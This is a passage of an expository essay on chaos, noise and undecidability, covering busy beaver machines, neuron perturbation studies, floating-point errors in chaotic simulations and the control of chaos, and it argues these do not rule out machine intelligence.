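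Their first theorem is that with noise, a program can compute the long-run statistics to any precision for almost every value of ε. This is roughly because noise blurs neighbouring positions together. If positions run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.001, the system can reliably keep only about a thousand positions apart, which amounts to about ten bits of memory. Predicting the statistics then resembles tracking movement between a limited number of regions.

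As a toy example, suppose that at each step a system in the left half of its range has a 20 per cent chance of moving to the right half, and a system in the right half has a 10 per cent chance of moving back. In the long run, movements in the two directions must balance, so 0.2 times the share of time on the left equals 0.1 times the share on the right. The system therefore spends one third of its time on the left and two thirds on the right, although nobody can say for certain which half it will be in on the thousandth step.

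Other theorems in the paper limit how long the calculation takes. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule meets a technical condition, then at precisions finer than the noise, the time needed grows only as a power of the number of digits required. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) reduced the memory needed.

These results help predict typical behaviour rather than an exact path, but they do not make a brain easy to model. They assume the forecaster already has the rule, which Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can obtain for a brain. Even a calculation that is possible in principle can be too large to carry out. For example, dividing the range of each of 100 variables into ten parts gives 10^100 regions to keep track of.

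Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise destroys uncomputable behaviour in every system with a finite number of variables. Their example of a noisy physical system that would stay Turing-equivalent is an ordinary computer with unlimited storage. It stores more data by adding memory instead of packing more digits into one position, and its circuits correct small disturbances. An ordinary computer, given unlimited storage, is therefore the system in this section whose undecidability best withstands noise.

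### Computers have the same property

The Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Enthusiasts have designed patterns that work as wires, logic gates and memory, and on an unlimited grid these can be combined to carry out any computation. So no general method can determine whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out, even though a beginner can program the game in an afternoon.

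*Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, an essay on Wolfram's ideas, describes an ordinary computer running Microsoft Excel as a very close approximation to a universal machine. With unlimited memory, any general-purpose computer would have undecidable long-run behaviour.

General-purpose computers have provably unpredictable behaviour, and people have built billions of them, so this kind of unpredictability does not prevent a system from being engineered. The computers' designers had to make sure that the machine carries out each instruction correctly. They did not have to predict what every possible program would eventually do, and Turing had already proved that no general method could.

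Undecidability is a consequence of what makes these machines useful, their ability to run arbitrary programs. If one method could determine, for every program and input, whether a machine would stop, the machine could not be Turing-equivalent. A designer who insisted on that much predictability would have to give up this ability.

One objection is that no real computer has unlimited memory. Wolfram pointed out in 1985 that a cellular automaton with a fixed number of cells must eventually die out, stop changing or repeat an earlier state, so its fate is always decidable in principle. The same is true of a laptop. The physicist David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that the undecidability results are profound but have "no implications for humans". According to the magazine, other physicists regard infinite theories as an essential approximation to the real world. Climate scientists, for example,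 treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can analyse it molecule by molecule. Moore called it "sort of solipsistic" to say there are no infinite problems because life is finite.

The objection doesn't help the argument against AI, because a brain is finite too. If the critic idealises the brain as an unlimited system, they should idealise the laptop the same way. If both are treated as finite, the behaviour of neither is undecidable. In practice, a laptop, like Lorenz's computer, has far too many possible states for anyone to wait for one to repeat.

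The reply proves only that Turing equivalence, and the undecidability that comes with it, do not prevent people from building something. It does not prove that anyone can build an intelligent machine. Many Turing-equivalent systems do nothing clever, and a computer's ability to run any program does not help anyone find the right one. Computer designers also had a complete description of what each step should do, and nobody has a comparable description of thinking. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that an adequate model of the mind is unobtainable needs a separate answer.

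### The busy beaver

Undecidability theorems rule out methods that work in every case. The physicist Naoto Shiraishi and a colleague proved in 2021 that no general method can determine whether energy will spread evenly through a material. "If you think too generally, you will fail," Shiraishi told Quanta Magazine. Physicists can still work out the answer for particular materials.

The busy beaver problem shows how far people can get by analyzing programs one at a time. Consider Turing machines with n internal states (not counting the halting state) that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any that stops. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 as a simple example of something that no program can compute for every n. If a program could, we could use it to solve the halting problem for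 these machines, because any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop.

Some individual values can still be proved. S(1) is 1, S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum.

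An online collaboration proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how. A five-state machine has ten entries in its table of rules, with 21 possibilities for each, so there are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, such machines. Leaving out machines that were equivalent to others, or differed only in ways that could not matter, reduced this to 181,385,789. The collaborators had to establish whether each one stops.

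To show that a machine stops, they could just run it. To show that a machine never stops, they usually looked for a set of situations that the machine could not leave, that included the starting one, and that contained no stopping point. For example, one simple program starts with the number 1, repeatedly adds 2, and stops if it reaches an even number. Adding 2 to an odd number always gives another odd number, so the program never leaves the odd numbers and never stops.

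The collaborators wrote programs, called deciders, that search for such sets. No decider works for every machine, and 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered by watching it that it never halts. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. The collaborators checked the whole result with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

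The same approach will not work for every n. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Gödel's implies that nobody can prove this from the axioms. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine stops if and only if the conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) would be at least as hard as settling the conjecture.

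Researchers are now working on machines with six states. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. One six-state machine is known to stop after more steps than a tower of powers 10^10^10^… with 11 million tens, and the record holder takes far longer. Nobody could ever run these machines to the end, but people proved that they stop by finding rules that skip over enormous numbers of steps at once. Even a very long computation can therefore have shortcuts.

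Whether one undecided machine, Antihydra, ever stops is an arithmetic problem that is simple to state. A sequence starts with 8, and each number after that is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine will almost certainly never stop, but nobody has proved that it won't.

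AI systems now contribute to this work, including one that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge describe in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) that the system found compact rules describing how 11 six-state machines behave, and proved them in a form that a computer could check. Even with these exact descriptions, nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 machines stops.

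### Programs that come with proofs

Engineers are in a better position than the busy beaver collaborators, who had to analyze every machine of a given size, however strange. An engineer can choose a program that is easy to reason about, or rewrite one that isn't.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and shares the processor among other programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires. They proved, among other things, that every request to the kernel finishes, which solves the halting problem for this one program. The proof took a lot of work, running to some 200,000 lines, and it assumed that both the hardware and the compiler that translated the C code into machine instructions worked correctly.

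The guarantees proved about the seL4 kernel hold whatever software people run on it, including programs that nobody can predict.

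## From 1989: whether a digital computer can imitate a chaotic brain

The undecidability theorems apply to ordinary computers, so they can't show that brains have something computers lack. Continuity might be such a thing, because a brain's voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly, whereas a digital computer rounds every quantity to a limited number of digits. If the brain is chaotic, rounding errors in a simulation of it will grow. People were already arguing about this in December 1989 on comp.ai, a discussion group on Usenet, a forerunner of web forums.

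David Chalmers, then a doctoral student at Indiana University and later a well-known philosopher of mind, had posted a defence of thinking machines. Chalmers (1989) held that thinking depends on a pattern of causes and effects, whatever the material, and that computers can capture any such pattern. He had never seen a convincing example of a process too "analog" for a computer to model. He rejected one candidate in advance, the motion of several bodies under gravity. No general formula gives the bodies' positions at every future time, but a program can work them out step by step.

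Presting (1989), who worked for the computer manufacturer Amdahl, replied on the same day, 21 December. He accepted that a program can predict any physical system to any desired accuracy, given enough time. But a machine playing Turing's imitation game has to answer at the speed of conversation. This time limit sets a minimum error at each step for a given processor and algorithm, and in a chaotic system that error grows until the model is useless. As with any chaotic forecast, a more accurate computer would delay this only a little.

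Presting described this as a rough sketch of a proof that programs cannot model every causal system. If modelling a system means following its exact path in real time, he was right. But he added that his argument does not rule out strong AI, the idea that a suitable program would have a mind, because nobody knows whether intelligence requires chaos. He thought only that the brain was complicated enough to be as chaotic as a flowing fluid, so people modelling human behaviour might have to deal with the problem.

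Even if intelligence requires chaos, a computer can be chaotic too, as Lorenz's weather simulation was. The difficulty Presting raises is in matching the chaos of another system, and a biological copy would have the same difficulty. If somebody duplicated a brain atom by atom, heat would jostle the molecules in the two brains differently and the brains would soon diverge, but nobody would conclude that the duplicate couldn't think.

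### An individual or a member of a type

Chalmers wrote a fuller answer, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, in 1993, but most of it remained unpublished until Chalmers (2012). He described a computation as a list of parts, each with a finite number of possible states, plus rules for how each part's next state depends on the current states of all the parts and any input. A physical system carries out the computation if its own parts reliably change in the corresponding way. He argued that a brain's causal organisation fits such a description, so anything that carried out the same computation would share the mental properties that depend on this organisation.

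Chaos is an obvious objection to imitating a brain on a digital computer, because a list of finite states leaves out the fine detail that chaos amplifies. Chalmers replied that mental processes are unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity in the brain, because background noise would wash out anything that precise. A simulation might not do exactly what a particular brain does on a particular occasion, but it would still do something the brain "might have produced had background noise been a little different". He thought defenders of AI needed to claim only that.

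His reply separates copying an individual from building a member of a type. Suppose a woman asked to name a city says Lisbon, but might have said Oslo on another day or with slightly different noise in her brain. A machine that copies what her brain does has to say Lisbon. A machine of the same type only has to answer as such a person might, so it could say Oslo. Chaos prevents a machine from copying her for more than a short time, but it doesn't rule out a machine of the same type. Turing had used the same idea when he let a digital computer imitate a differential analyser by matching the spread of its answers, and the philosopher Jonathan Simon later applied a version of it to Landgrebe and Smith's case.

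Chalmers was writing about a narrow type, a simulation of one particular brain that would share that person's habits and memories. AGI is a wider type that needs only general human abilities, so its builders do not have to capture anyone's memories.

People who hope to copy a particular person into a computer, often called mind uploading, need the narrow type. Chaos does not rule this out, but they would have to measure whatever makes her the person she is. That probably does not include the exact electrical state of her brain at one moment, since surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients usually wake with their memories. It more likely includes the strengths of the connections between neurons, which nobody can yet measure across a whole human brain. An accurate copy would then begin to diverge from the original, much as the original's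 own future would have changed if a few molecules had moved differently. Whether the copy would be the same person is a separate question about personal identity.

Chalmers's reply also leaves open whether anybody can find the right computation. He argued that a description of the brain's causal organisation exists, while Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can obtain one. The reply depends on two assumptions about noise and rounding. The first is that the brain does not protect something like the thirtieth decimal place of a voltage from noise and use it. If it did, a computer that rounded that digit away would lose something important. The second is that rounding errors act like a little extra noise. If they instead pushed a simulation consistently in one direction, it would behave in ways the brain never would. Neuroscientists have evidence about the first assumption and mathematicians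 about the second.

### What one extra spike does

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports recordings from neurons in living rats, in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to, and a detectable rise in the firing rate of the local network. That is a large effect for one spike, though the number can't keep multiplying by 28, or every extra spike would end in a seizure.

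London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts regardless of what the animal senses. A typical cortical neuron fires when its voltage rises roughly 20 millivolts above its resting level. With that much noise, only four to nine levels can be distinguished between rest and firing, which is about two or three binary digits, compared with the 53 that ordinary computer arithmetic keeps. Neurons can gain precision by averaging over time or over many cells, but a brain that relied on the tenth decimal place of one voltage at one instant would not work.

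They concluded that to compute reliably, the cortex must either use firing rates, which hardly depend on any one spike, or produce very large, sudden voltage changes that noise cannot hide. They rarely saw such changes. So the sensitivity that makes an individual brain so hard to copy is also evidence that the brain does not need exact detail to function.

Some neurons are much more precise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. In the layer of cortex they studied, more than 70 per cent of spikes came in brief periods, lasting milliseconds, after a touch. The number of spikes often varied as little from touch to touch as is theoretically possible. This is evidence against the idea that spike timing doesn't matter in the cortex, but it does not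 support the argument from chaos, because responses this repeatable are not sensitive to tiny differences, and a computer can easily keep time to a millisecond.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) investigated how a network can be both so sensitive and so reliable in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*. They used a detailed digital simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. They saved the complete state of the simulation and resumed it twice, with different random numbers standing in for molecular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, it was no longer possible to tell that the two runs had started from the same state.

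Nolte and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the noise fixed, so that both runs received the same random numbers. One extra spike in one neuron made the runs diverge completely, as did a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The simulated tissue was therefore chaotic as well as noisy. Yet a weak signal of the kind that arrives from the senses briefly overcame the chaos, and many neurons responded with spikes that were reliable to the millisecond.

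The researchers modelled chaotic brain tissue on a digital computer. No two runs took the same path, but the simulated tissue responded to a stimulus in much the same way each time, which is close to what Chalmers needed. But the simulation covers a tiny fraction of a rat's brain and does not think, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for anything as large as a mind.

A network can also be sensitive to single spikes without being chaotic. *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2012) studies a much simpler model in which all the Lyapunov exponents are negative, so very small differences die out. Each path through the network's possible states lies inside a kind of tube, and small disturbances that stay within it disappear. Adding or removing a spike usually pushes the network into another tube, and neighbouring tubes separate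 exponentially. Without noise, a simulation of such a network with small enough rounding errors would stay on the right path indefinitely. But the tubes become narrower as the number of neurons and connections grows, and real brains are always noisy.

Monteforte and Wolf's model therefore responds differently to tiny disturbances than Nolte and colleagues' model does, but in both, one spike changes everything that follows. The effect can extend to behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in a rat's motor cortex moved a whisker, and stimulating one in the touch area made the animal respond, weakly but to a statistically significant degree.

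### Awake mice and the edge of chaos

In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to trigger spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while they recorded from 100 to 300 neighbours. They stimulated 54 neurons in six mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other neurons fired more than before, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. Earlier estimates had suggested that one neuron's spikes influence less than 1 per cent of other neurons.

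The response grew more slowly than the disturbance, roughly as the number of extra spikes raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.3. With a power of 0.26, seven extra spikes produce only about 1.7 times the response to one. The response also contained enough information for a machine-learning program to identify the stimulated neuron far more often than chance, using only the activity of the other neurons.

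That result complicates London and colleagues' view that most of the variation is noise. If the rest of the network can respond to one neuron's unexpected spikes, the brain may use them. But a spike is a large, definite event that a digital simulation can represent, unlike a digit far down a voltage's decimal expansion. In their commentary, *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) say it is still a mystery why the network responds differently to triggered and spontaneous spikes.

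Ribeiro and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of criticality. In the simplest model of this idea, each spike triggers m further spikes on average. If m is below 1, a single spike leads to an average cascade of 1/(1 − m) spikes, counting itself. That makes 2 spikes if m is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If m is above 1, activity can grow until something stops it. At exactly 1, the critical point, cascades of every size occur, with no typical size. *How critical is brain criticality?* (O'Byrne and Jerbi, 2022) describes criticality as the brink of a transition between order and randomness, where systems are remarkably good at processing information. A closely related idea is that brains work best at the edge of chaos, where small differences are about to start growing.

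Neuroscientists disagree about the evidence. In an interview for The Transmitter (2025), Keith Hengen and Woody Shew, who had surveyed more than 300 studies, argued that the brain actively regulates itself to stay near the critical point. They think many studies that failed to find criticality would have found it with newer methods. But Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied the tests from one prominent paper to two systems that are not critical, and both passed every test. *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (2022) defends the idea against objections of this kind. The most recent work suggests that the brain does not operate at a single distance from the critical point. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons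 in awake mice and found overlapping groups at different distances from it. The groups linked to the animal's alertness were the closest.

If intelligence requires a network near the critical point, that would be a demanding condition. But it concerns how activity spreads on average, so a designer could meet it without reproducing the exact path of any brain's activity. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced their main findings in a digital simulation of a near-critical network, which they had to tune by hand. Farrell and Toyoizumi want to know how a network could tune itself.

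### Can analog systems do more than computers?

Presting's second argument doesn't depend on speed. He thought that each state of an analog system encodes an infinite amount of information, while a processor has only finitely many states. If brains could use that information, they might solve problems that no digital computer can solve, however long it runs.

This is mathematically possible. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that artificial neural networks can compute more than Turing machines if their connection strengths can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits. The extra power comes from those digits. For example, a connection's strength could be a binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it doesn't. A network that doubles this number repeatedly, as the doubling map does, can read off the digits one at a time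 and so solve the halting problem. But somebody would first have to set the connection to exactly this strength, which no program can calculate.

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found something similar in ordinary physics in 1981. They considered a wave that spreads out in three dimensions, with a starting shape that a computer can calculate to any accuracy. If the starting height depends only on the distance r from the centre, according to some function f(r), and the wave is momentarily at rest and travels at speed 1, then its height at the centre at time t is

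f(t) + t f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of f. The slope matters because waves from every direction arrive at the centre together. A function can be computable even though its slope is not, because very small ripples may hardly change its height and still be steep. Pour-El and Richards used such a function, so the height at the centre at time 1 is a number that no program can compute.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to conscious machines, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) list this result among the reasons someone might think consciousness needs analog processes. They add that nobody has shown that brains compute anything a digital computer can't, or that consciousness would require such computation if they did. Chalmers said he knew of no evidence in current physics for processes that computers could not simulate.

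Noise is a more direct answer. Siegelmann and Sontag's network has to read digits arbitrarily far along a number, the solution of the wave equation depends on arbitrarily fine ripples, and Moore's particle computes with the later digits of a number. Any random disturbance would scramble the digits and blur the ripples. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under fairly general assumptions about the noise, analog networks can recognise no more patterns than a machine with a fixed, finite memory, which makes them weaker than Turing machines. Brains are full of noise, so anyone who thinks they outdo computers in this way has to explain how they overcome it.

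Even with noise, an analog device may do a particular job faster or with less energy than a digital one. Speed matters for Presting's machine, which has to keep up with a conversation, but a slow simulation is an engineering problem that may be solvable. Campero and colleagues also point out that an argument for analog processes counts only against digital machines. If the brain's analog character is essential, engineers could try to build analog hardware.

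### Where digital arithmetic goes wrong

Chalmers's second assumption, that rounding acts like a little extra noise, is false for some systems, most clearly the doubling map. Computers usually store numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits. Here is what happens if a computer starts from 0.3, the forecaster's measurement in the earlier table, and keeps doubling.

| Step | Exact value | Computed value |
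|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 (very nearly) |
| 48 | 0.8 | 0.796875 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.1875 |
| 52 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 53 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 54 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.4 | 0 |

The exact values repeat 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 forever. The computed ones reach zero at step 54 and stay there. In binary, 0.3 has infinitely many digits, and the computer keeps only the first 53 significant ones. Each doubling uses up one of these, as before, and the computer puts a zero in the empty place at the end, until only zeros remain. Typical starting values reach zero after about 53 steps, and very small ones take longer.

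The computer's only arithmetic error in this calculation comes from rounding the starting value. Yet the computed system always ends up at a single point, which is nothing like noise. For almost every starting value, the true system spends equal time in every part of its range, so the computed one is not even a poor example of this type of system.

Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, asked whether this is just a quirk. They noted that scientists who simulate chaotic systems have long given up on exact paths and rely on averages instead, as Chalmers did. To test whether the averages are right, they replaced the 2 in the doubling map with other numbers β, giving the rule x → βx mod 1. An exact formula gives the true long-run averages for this rule. Using single precision, which has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1,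 they found every cycle that the computed values can end in and the share of starting values that lead to each. From this they could work out the averages a computer would give over infinitely many endless runs.

Even values of β all lead to zero. For odd values such as 3, 5 and 7, the averages are nearly right, although the errors are about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would explain. Fractions are the most worrying because the results look plausible but are wrong, with errors reaching about 2.5 per cent for 5/4, 7.5 per cent for 3/2 and 14 per cent for 4/3.

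The errors arise because the true system contains infinitely many repeating paths, and a computer loses most of them. Under the doubling map, for example, 1/3 goes to 2/3 and 2/3 goes back to 1/3. Neither number has a finite binary expansion, so the computer can't store either exactly, and a path that starts nearby soon moves away. When β is 3/2, the true system has cycles of every length of three or more, but the single-precision version has only ten cycles, the longest with 11,050 steps. Boghosian and colleagues argued that more precision would not fix the problem, and suspected that it makes many published simulations of turbulence and molecules substantially inaccurate.

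The appeal to types would be much weaker if simulations of chaotic systems generally got their averages badly wrong. A simulated brain might then settle into patterns that no real brain produces, without any obvious sign of the error.

### Larger systems and better rounding

Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original paper, re-examined the result in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (2023). They pointed out that the doubling map is unusual because its arithmetic needs no rounding after the start. Most chaotic systems need rounding at every step, and these small errors can keep the simulation from collapsing. When the team used a number format in which the subtraction introduces rounding errors, the doubling map did not fall to zero. For fractional values of β, double precision also gave much more accurate averages than single precision.

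They then studied a larger system, devised by Lorenz in 1996, which has an adjustable number of variables. The simulated cycles grew exponentially longer as they added variables. This makes sense, because a computer that can store N values for one variable has N² combinations for two and N³ for three. The researchers expect a climate model with a million variables to take far longer to repeat itself than any computer could run. Adding variables also improved the averages more than adding precision did. A simulated brain would have billions of variables, so short cycles should not be a problem. But Klöwer and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far even high-precision simulations of such large systems depart from the exact solution.

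Another remedy is stochastic rounding. Ordinary rounding always goes to the nearest number the computer can store. Stochastic rounding takes a result three tenths of the way from one storable number to the next and rounds it up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, so it is right on average. Klöwer and colleagues found that this prevented repeating cycles even at low precision.

Stochastic rounding does not always help. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, tested four chaotic rules at every precision from 1 to 24 binary digits. For a rule with β of about 1.618, stochastic rounding made the final error about 165 times smaller than ordinary rounding did at 24 digits, but about 2.4 times larger at 11 digits. It has no effect on the doubling map, which requires no rounding. It can also fail when a run lands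 on a value that the computer handles exactly. For example, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) takes 3/4 to 3/4 with no rounding, so a run that reaches 3/4 stays there.

Ah-Weng and Coveney also found that long runs can be less accurate than short ones. With ordinary rounding at 24 digits, the average for x → 4x(1 − x) was most accurate after 95 steps, and the error eventually grew to about two hundred times its size at that point. They see this as a further reason to average over many short runs instead of a few long ones. That helps a scientist who wants to know a system's typical behaviour, but not someone who wants a simulated mind to keep going. A brain simulation with steps of a fortieth of a millisecond takes 144 million steps to cover an hour.

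A computer can also keep enough digits to follow the exact path for a chosen time. *Clean Numerical Simulation* (2016) describes one such method, and reports that double precision can give wrong answers even for averages if those averages change over time. A run of length t needs about λt/2.3 extra decimal digits, by the formula for the predictability horizon. In Lorenz's 1963 equations λ is about 0.9 per unit of time, so a run of 1,000 units needs about 390 more digits. This would be wasted effort for a brain, because nobody knows its starting state to anything like that accuracy and its noise would make it diverge from the simulation anyway.

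Putting the noise back is a repair that needs less computing. In the doubling map, suppose the computer fills the empty last place at each step with a random binary digit instead of a zero. The values then never collapse, and they spend the right share of time in each part of the range. Up to the last stored place, they also follow a true path of the system exactly. That path begins at a number whose later digits are the random ones the computer supplied. Nobody chose that number in advance, but it agrees with the intended one in every digit the computer stored. This is the doubling map's version of Chalmers's claim that a simulation can do what the real system might have done.

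Adding noise to a simulated brain is natural because real brains are noisy, and Nolte and colleagues' model already includes it. Checking whether the result is right is harder. Boghosian and colleagues could measure their errors because they had an exact formula for the correct averages. Nobody has such a formula for a brain, so researchers would have to compare simulated activity with recordings from real brains, and simulated behaviour with what people do.

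## From 1990: controlling chaotic systems and designing with them

Engineers usually want to keep a chaotic system in a useful state and rarely need it to follow an exact path. Keeping it in that state can be easy even when forecasting is hopeless. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) described how to hold a chaotic system steady with small, well-timed adjustments. They argued that chaos can help, because one chaotic system can do several jobs. Neural-network researchers have since trained networks that start out chaotic and used chaos theory to set up very deep ones.

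### Balancing on an unstable point

The rule x → rx(1 − x) is chaotic when r is 3.8, and x jumps irregularly between roughly 0.18 and 0.95. The rule sends the value 1 − 1/3.8, or about 0.737, to itself, so a system that starts exactly there stays there. A system that starts nearby soon leaves, because the slope of the rule at this fixed point is −1.8. A small deviation d becomes about −1.8d at the next step, almost twice as large and on the other side of the fixed point.

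Now suppose somebody can turn r up or down a little. Near the fixed point, changing r by Δr moves the next value by x(1 − x)Δr, or about 0.194Δr. The next deviation is therefore about

−1.8d + 0.194Δr

This is zero if Δr is 1.8d/0.194, or about 9.3d. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) uses the same map to explain the method. Here is what happens to a system that starts 0.01 above the fixed point, with and without control.

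| Step | Deviation without control | Deviation with control | Change made to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | +0.093 |
| 1 | −0.0184 | −0.0008 | −0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0318 | −0.000006 | −0.00005 |
| 3 | −0.0611 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.0958 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5 | −0.2072 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The controller needs three numbers: the position of the fixed point, the slope there, and the effect of changing r. With these, it can predict only one step ahead and only near the fixed point. The numbers can be rough, because small deviations would still shrink if the controller multiplied the deviation by anything between about 4.1 and 14.4 instead of 9.3.

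Suppose every measurement of x is wrong by 0.001. Near the fixed point, a forecaster's initial error grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, and at that rate it would be as large as the whole range in about a dozen steps. The controller measures again at every step, so the same error leaves a deviation of about 0.0018 that never builds up.

### Waiting for the right moment

The controller has to wait until the system comes close to the fixed point. If r can change by no more than 0.1, the rule works only within about 0.011 of that point. A chaotic trajectory eventually passes that close. If it spent equal time in every part of its range, the average wait would be about 36 steps, and limiting the change in r to 0.01 would make the wait ten times as long.

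The fixed point is one of infinitely many repeating paths in the system, all of them unstable. Another path alternates between 0.374 and 0.889, and a controller can hold the system there by the same method. To switch paths, the controller stops adjusting r, lets the system wander, and resumes when the system comes near the new path.

A stable system offers much less choice. With r at 2.8, the same rule settles at 0.643, and raising r to 2.9 only moves this to 0.655. Making a stable system behave very differently requires a large change. Ott and colleagues therefore suggested that engineers might deliberately build chaos into systems that need to serve several purposes. They also speculated, without giving evidence, that chaos may be necessary for the brain to regulate higher forms of life, which need the same flexibility.

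Sensitivity also helps because a tiny push at the right moment grows into a large change of course. Boccaletti and colleagues report that using such pushes to reach a chosen state, which they call "targeting", can shorten the wait for that state by orders of magnitude.

The method does not require the system's equations. Ott and colleagues assumed that the experimenter can record only one changing quantity, such as a voltage. In a long record, the experimenter looks for moments when the system nearly repeats itself, which reveal the unstable paths. The experimenter then estimates the slopes from how nearby states move apart, and finds the effect of the control setting by making small changes to it. These numbers are a model, so Landgrebe and Smith's point that a working device always has some model behind it still holds. But the model covers only a small neighbourhood for one step, and the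 experimenter obtains it from data.

Random disturbances make the method less reliable, but it still works. In a computer simulation, Ott and colleagues found that noise occasionally kicked the system away from the chosen point, and it wandered chaotically until it came back and the controller regained control. This happened less often when the noise was weaker. A controller of this type can therefore keep a system in the right state most of the time, but it can't guarantee that the system will never leave.

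### A metal ribbon

William Ditto and two colleagues first used the method on a physical system later in 1990. Boccaletti and colleagues describe the experiment, which used a ribbon of magnetic alloy 100 millimetres long and 0.025 millimetres thick, clamped at its lower end. The ribbon's stiffness changed in a magnetic field, so a field that rose and fell 0.85 times a second made it sway chaotically.

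The experimenters measured the ribbon's position once per cycle and used the measurements to locate the unstable fixed point, without writing down equations for the ribbon. They then held the ribbon in a regular motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, by adjusting the steady part of the magnetic field by no more than 9 per cent. They also stabilised a motion that repeats every two cycles. The calculations took about a thousandth as long as one swing of the ribbon, so the corrections always arrived in time.

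*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists other systems that experimenters have stabilised in this way, including an electronic circuit, a laser, a heated fluid and a chemical reaction. Boccaletti and colleagues also describe experiments that used related methods on a rabbit's heart and a slice of brain tissue.

These systems meet a specification, which Lorenz's weather simulation never had to do. Vincent (2001) points out that engineers had long applied ordinary control methods to machines that could become chaotic. Before 1990 they suppressed the chaos, and Ott and colleagues gave them a reason to keep it.

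### Sending a spacecraft to a comet

The best-known large-scale example predates the theory. In 1978 NASA launched ISEE-3, a spacecraft that measured the solar wind from an orbit around a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, toward the Sun. Orbits there are unstable. A small error roughly doubles every 16 days, so an uncorrected spacecraft drifts away within months.

eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE (International Cometary Explorer) mission* reports that controllers kept ISEE-3 in place until June 1982 with 15 corrections, on average 82 days apart. Together these changed its speed by only about 30 metres per second. According to Dunham, Folta and colleagues (2021), in *The Third International Sun-Earth Explorer, the First Halo Orbiter*, the controllers chose a method that cancels the unstable part of the motion. The adjustments to r in the example above do the same thing.

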